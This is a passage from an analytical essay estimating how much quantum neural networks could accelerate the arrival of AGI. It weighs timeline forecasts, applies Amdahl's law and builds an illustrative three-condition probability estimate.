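| AGI (Hassabis) | 2028 or 2029 |
| First practical quantum applications (Krishna) | By 2029 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus, July 2026) | October 2032 |
| Fault-tolerant machine with billions of gates (Painter) | 2033 or later |
| General quantum applications (Preskill's older estimate) | Around 2049 |
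| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel) | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Quantum matrix multiplication cheaper than on GPUs (Gundlach and colleagues) | After 2050 in almost every case |

Recent news is more optimistic about quantum computers than Painter was. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026) reports that actual uses and scientific breakthroughs are expected "within years, not decades", and that the European Commission plans to set aside up to €50 billion for quantum computing and AI. But a machine useful for chemistry may still be far too small or slow to train a large network.

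### If AGI comes early

If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive at about the same time as the first practical quantum applications. Developers would have almost no time to find a useful quantum network, train it at scale and build it into a larger AI system. Even the later Metaculus date is earlier than Painter's earliest date.

Hassabis has changed his estimate quickly, though. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. Companies that sell AI also benefit when people expect rapid progress, just as IBM benefits from optimism about quantum computers.

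METR's trend is independent evidence for an early date. In its original tests, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, such an error would shift the date at which AI reaches any given task length by about five months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about quantum hardware.

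A more serious doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. One of the forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that projected an extremely rapid takeoff in AI capabilities within a few years. Naam finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than these forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than they predicted. If real work is the better guide, AGI may come later than the trend suggests.

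### If AGI comes late

The later AGI arrives, the more time researchers will have to experiment with large quantum networks first. If Painter's machine appeared in 2033 and AGI in 2050, they would have 17 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with the median date of 2050, this implies roughly a 60% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050.

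Whether quantum networks would bring AGI forward in that time depends on why AGI is late. The delay may come partly from how AGI is defined, since a system could match skilled people at most cognitive work in the 2030s and take another decade to beat the top tenth in every occupation. Laboratories might also slow down on purpose. In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A slowdown would give quantum researchers time to catch up, but it wouldn't create a technical problem for them to solve.

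Quantum neural networks would matter most if AGI were delayed because classical methods had stopped improving. Even then, they would help only if a quantum circuit could supply what classical methods lacked. Better judgment on open-ended tasks, for example, might require new kinds of feedback rather than a new kind of computer.

### Amdahl's law

How much a faster method helps depends on how much of the job it covers. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up as

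S = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s],

where p is the share of the work that the new method covers and s is how much faster it does that share. If a quantum computer did 5% of the work instantly, the whole job would go 1/0.95 times as fast, a gain of about 5%. If it did that 5% ten times as fast, the gain would be 4.7%. A ten-year path to AGI would become about six months shorter at most, and it would not become shorter at all if the 5% had slack.

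The Anthropic figures show how strict this limit is. Users of its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet overall progress sped up only 1.9-fold. If both numbers are right and AI caused the whole speed-up, AI sped up about 52% of the work and left the rest unchanged. This is only a rough illustration, because the staff's estimates come from informal polls and interviews. Even an infinitely fast quantum method would have to apply to at least 47% of the work to match the 1.9-fold gain.

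Data clustering is one of the more promising quantum applications, but it is only a small part of developing a model. Matrix multiplication is a much larger part, and the quantum method for it is slower per dollar than classical computing at any practical size.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed workload. If a step becomes much faster, developers may do much more of it and obtain abilities that were impractical before. The law therefore gives a fair estimate of the benefit from a quantum tool that speeds up existing work, but it could underestimate the benefit from a quantum network that does something new.

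### Three conditions

For quantum neural networks to be what makes AGI possible, three things would have to be true. AGI must not arrive before capable quantum computers do. Progress with classical computing must have stalled, so that more chips, data and research no longer bring AGI closer. And quantum neural networks must remove the obstacle that stalled it. The chance of all three is the product of the probabilities below, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

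| Condition | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived first | 20% | 70% |
| Classical progress is stuck | 20% | 50% |
| Quantum neural networks relieve what is stuck | 1% | 20% |
| All three | 0.04% | 7% |

The low case roughly matches the views of people who expect AGI within a few years, and the high case roughly matches those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The 20% for the last condition is generous, because nobody has yet found a quantum network that is trainable, hard to simulate and useful for everyday data.

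The second condition is more likely once we know that the first holds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that classical progress gets stuck, in which case AGI doesn't arrive first, and that AGI otherwise has a 60% chance of arriving first. AGI then fails to arrive first in 52% of cases, and progress is stuck in 38% of those, almost twice the original 20%. Multiplying by 20% instead of 38% would therefore understate the quantum case.

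The last condition matters most. Starting from the low case, raising only the first probability to its high value gives a total of 0.14%, raising only the second gives 0.1%, and raising only the third gives 0.8%. Even if AGI were certain to come late and classical progress were certain to stall, the total could not exceed the chance that quantum networks would solve the problem. The best way to improve the estimate is therefore to find out whether quantum networks can learn something useful that classical networks can't, which would help much more than forecasting AGI more precisely.

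If a quantum network that met all three conditions brought AGI forward by ten years, the average saving would be about eight months in the high case and a day and a half in the low case. Even in the high case, though, there is a 93% chance that this route saves no time.

The calculation leaves out smaller benefits, such as a quantum method that saves a few months while classical progress continues. It also leaves out quantum algorithms with no trained circuit. Including these algorithms would raise the third probability, but the increase would be evidence for quantum computing in general rather than for quantum neural networks.

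### Earlier estimates

Nobody appears to have surveyed experts on how much quantum computing would change the date of AGI, and the published estimates are mostly informal. In an old forum discussion, *Is research on quantum computing likely to accelerate AGI timelines?*, a researcher who worked on quantum computers was tempted to split the odds evenly between AGI arriving before computers with more than 40 entangled qubits and quantum computers speeding up AGI only marginally.

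The first outcome now looks wrong. Noisy processors now have more than 40 qubits, and in 2023 researchers from Harvard and the company QuEra used a 280-qubit processor to make 48 logical qubits. The prediction of a marginal effect still stands. The researcher also warned that people had probably been just as pessimistic about digital computers shortly before they became widespread.

*Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research (ABRIDGED)* (Sevilla, 2019) summarizes a paper by Sevilla and Pablo Moreno, who tentatively concluded that knowledge of quantum computing was unlikely to help with the current bottlenecks in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In his longer report, Sevilla argued that quantum computers would affect AI mostly by adding computing power, because researchers were mainly looking for faster versions of known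 algorithms. On this view, quantum computers could make AGI arrive sooner, but only by as much as an equivalent increase in classical computing power would.

*Implications of Quantum Computing*, another version of the post, adds that Grover's advantage shrinks when many machines share the work. One classical computer needs about 10¹² steps to search 10¹² options, and one quantum computer needs about 10⁶, a million times fewer. If a million machines of each kind split the list, each classical computer needs 10⁶ steps and each quantum computer needs 1,000, so the advantage falls to a factor of a thousand. This matters for AI because developers already train models on very large numbers of chips. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

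### If classical chips stop improving

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that GPU progress might stall in the 2030s. Spending also can't keep growing at its present rate. Anthropic's compute spending is running at close to $40 billion a year and has been growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. If both chips and budgets reached their limits, developers would have a strong reason to try other hardware.

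If GPUs stopped improving, the gap would stop widening, but it wouldn't close. In the earlier example, where quantum operations per dollar improve tenfold a year, freezing GPUs at their present level cuts the time to parity from 16 years to 13. Developers could keep buying existing GPUs in the meantime.

Classical hardware can improve in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues mention optical chips, which compute with light, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, as possible successors to GPUs. Either might be easier to use for existing neural networks than a quantum computer.

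Software could keep improving too, though perhaps more slowly. If the largest gains come from designs that work better at greater scale, as Ho suggests, slower growth in computing would also slow software progress. Quantum computing would have its best chance if both stalled, and the high case above already includes a 50% probability of such a stall if AGI hasn't arrived.

### Algorithms that nobody has invented yet

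A working fault-tolerant quantum computer might lead to algorithms that nobody can foresee today, which is a good reason not to set the third probability to zero.

But the limits on loading data and reading out results would also apply to new algorithms. A new algorithm might have a classical counterpart, as the quantum recommendation algorithm did, and the most useful new algorithm might not be a neural network.

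Discovering how to use new hardware also takes time. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for general-purpose computing on GPUs, in 2007. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two GPUs, won a major competition by a wide margin, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. If a suitable quantum computer appeared in 2033 and progress followed the same pace, the equivalents of AlexNet and ChatGPT would come in 2038 and 2048. AI could shorten this by helping to search for quantum algorithms, but a system that could do most of that research would already be close to AGI.

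### The example of GPUs

Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw graphics for video games, and few people expected them to transform machine learning. A sceptic in 2005 could have listed many reasons why progress in AI didn't depend on them. Sevilla noted that advances in parallel computing arguably made the deep learning revolution possible, and that quantum computing might do something similar.

The comparison between quantum computers and GPUs is fair as a warning against overconfidence, but GPUs had advantages that quantum computers lack. Neural networks already relied on matrix multiplication, and GPUs did it faster than ordinary processors at the sizes researchers were using. GPUs were also cheap to buy, and gamers had already paid for much of their development. Researchers could run familiar networks on them without needing a new theory of learning.

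Quantum computers are slower at that arithmetic, so they need new algorithms before they can help. They are also expensive and have no comparable mass market. The case for quantum networks would be much stronger if one completed a training job that developers already care about, at a lower cost than a GPU, on a machine they could rent.
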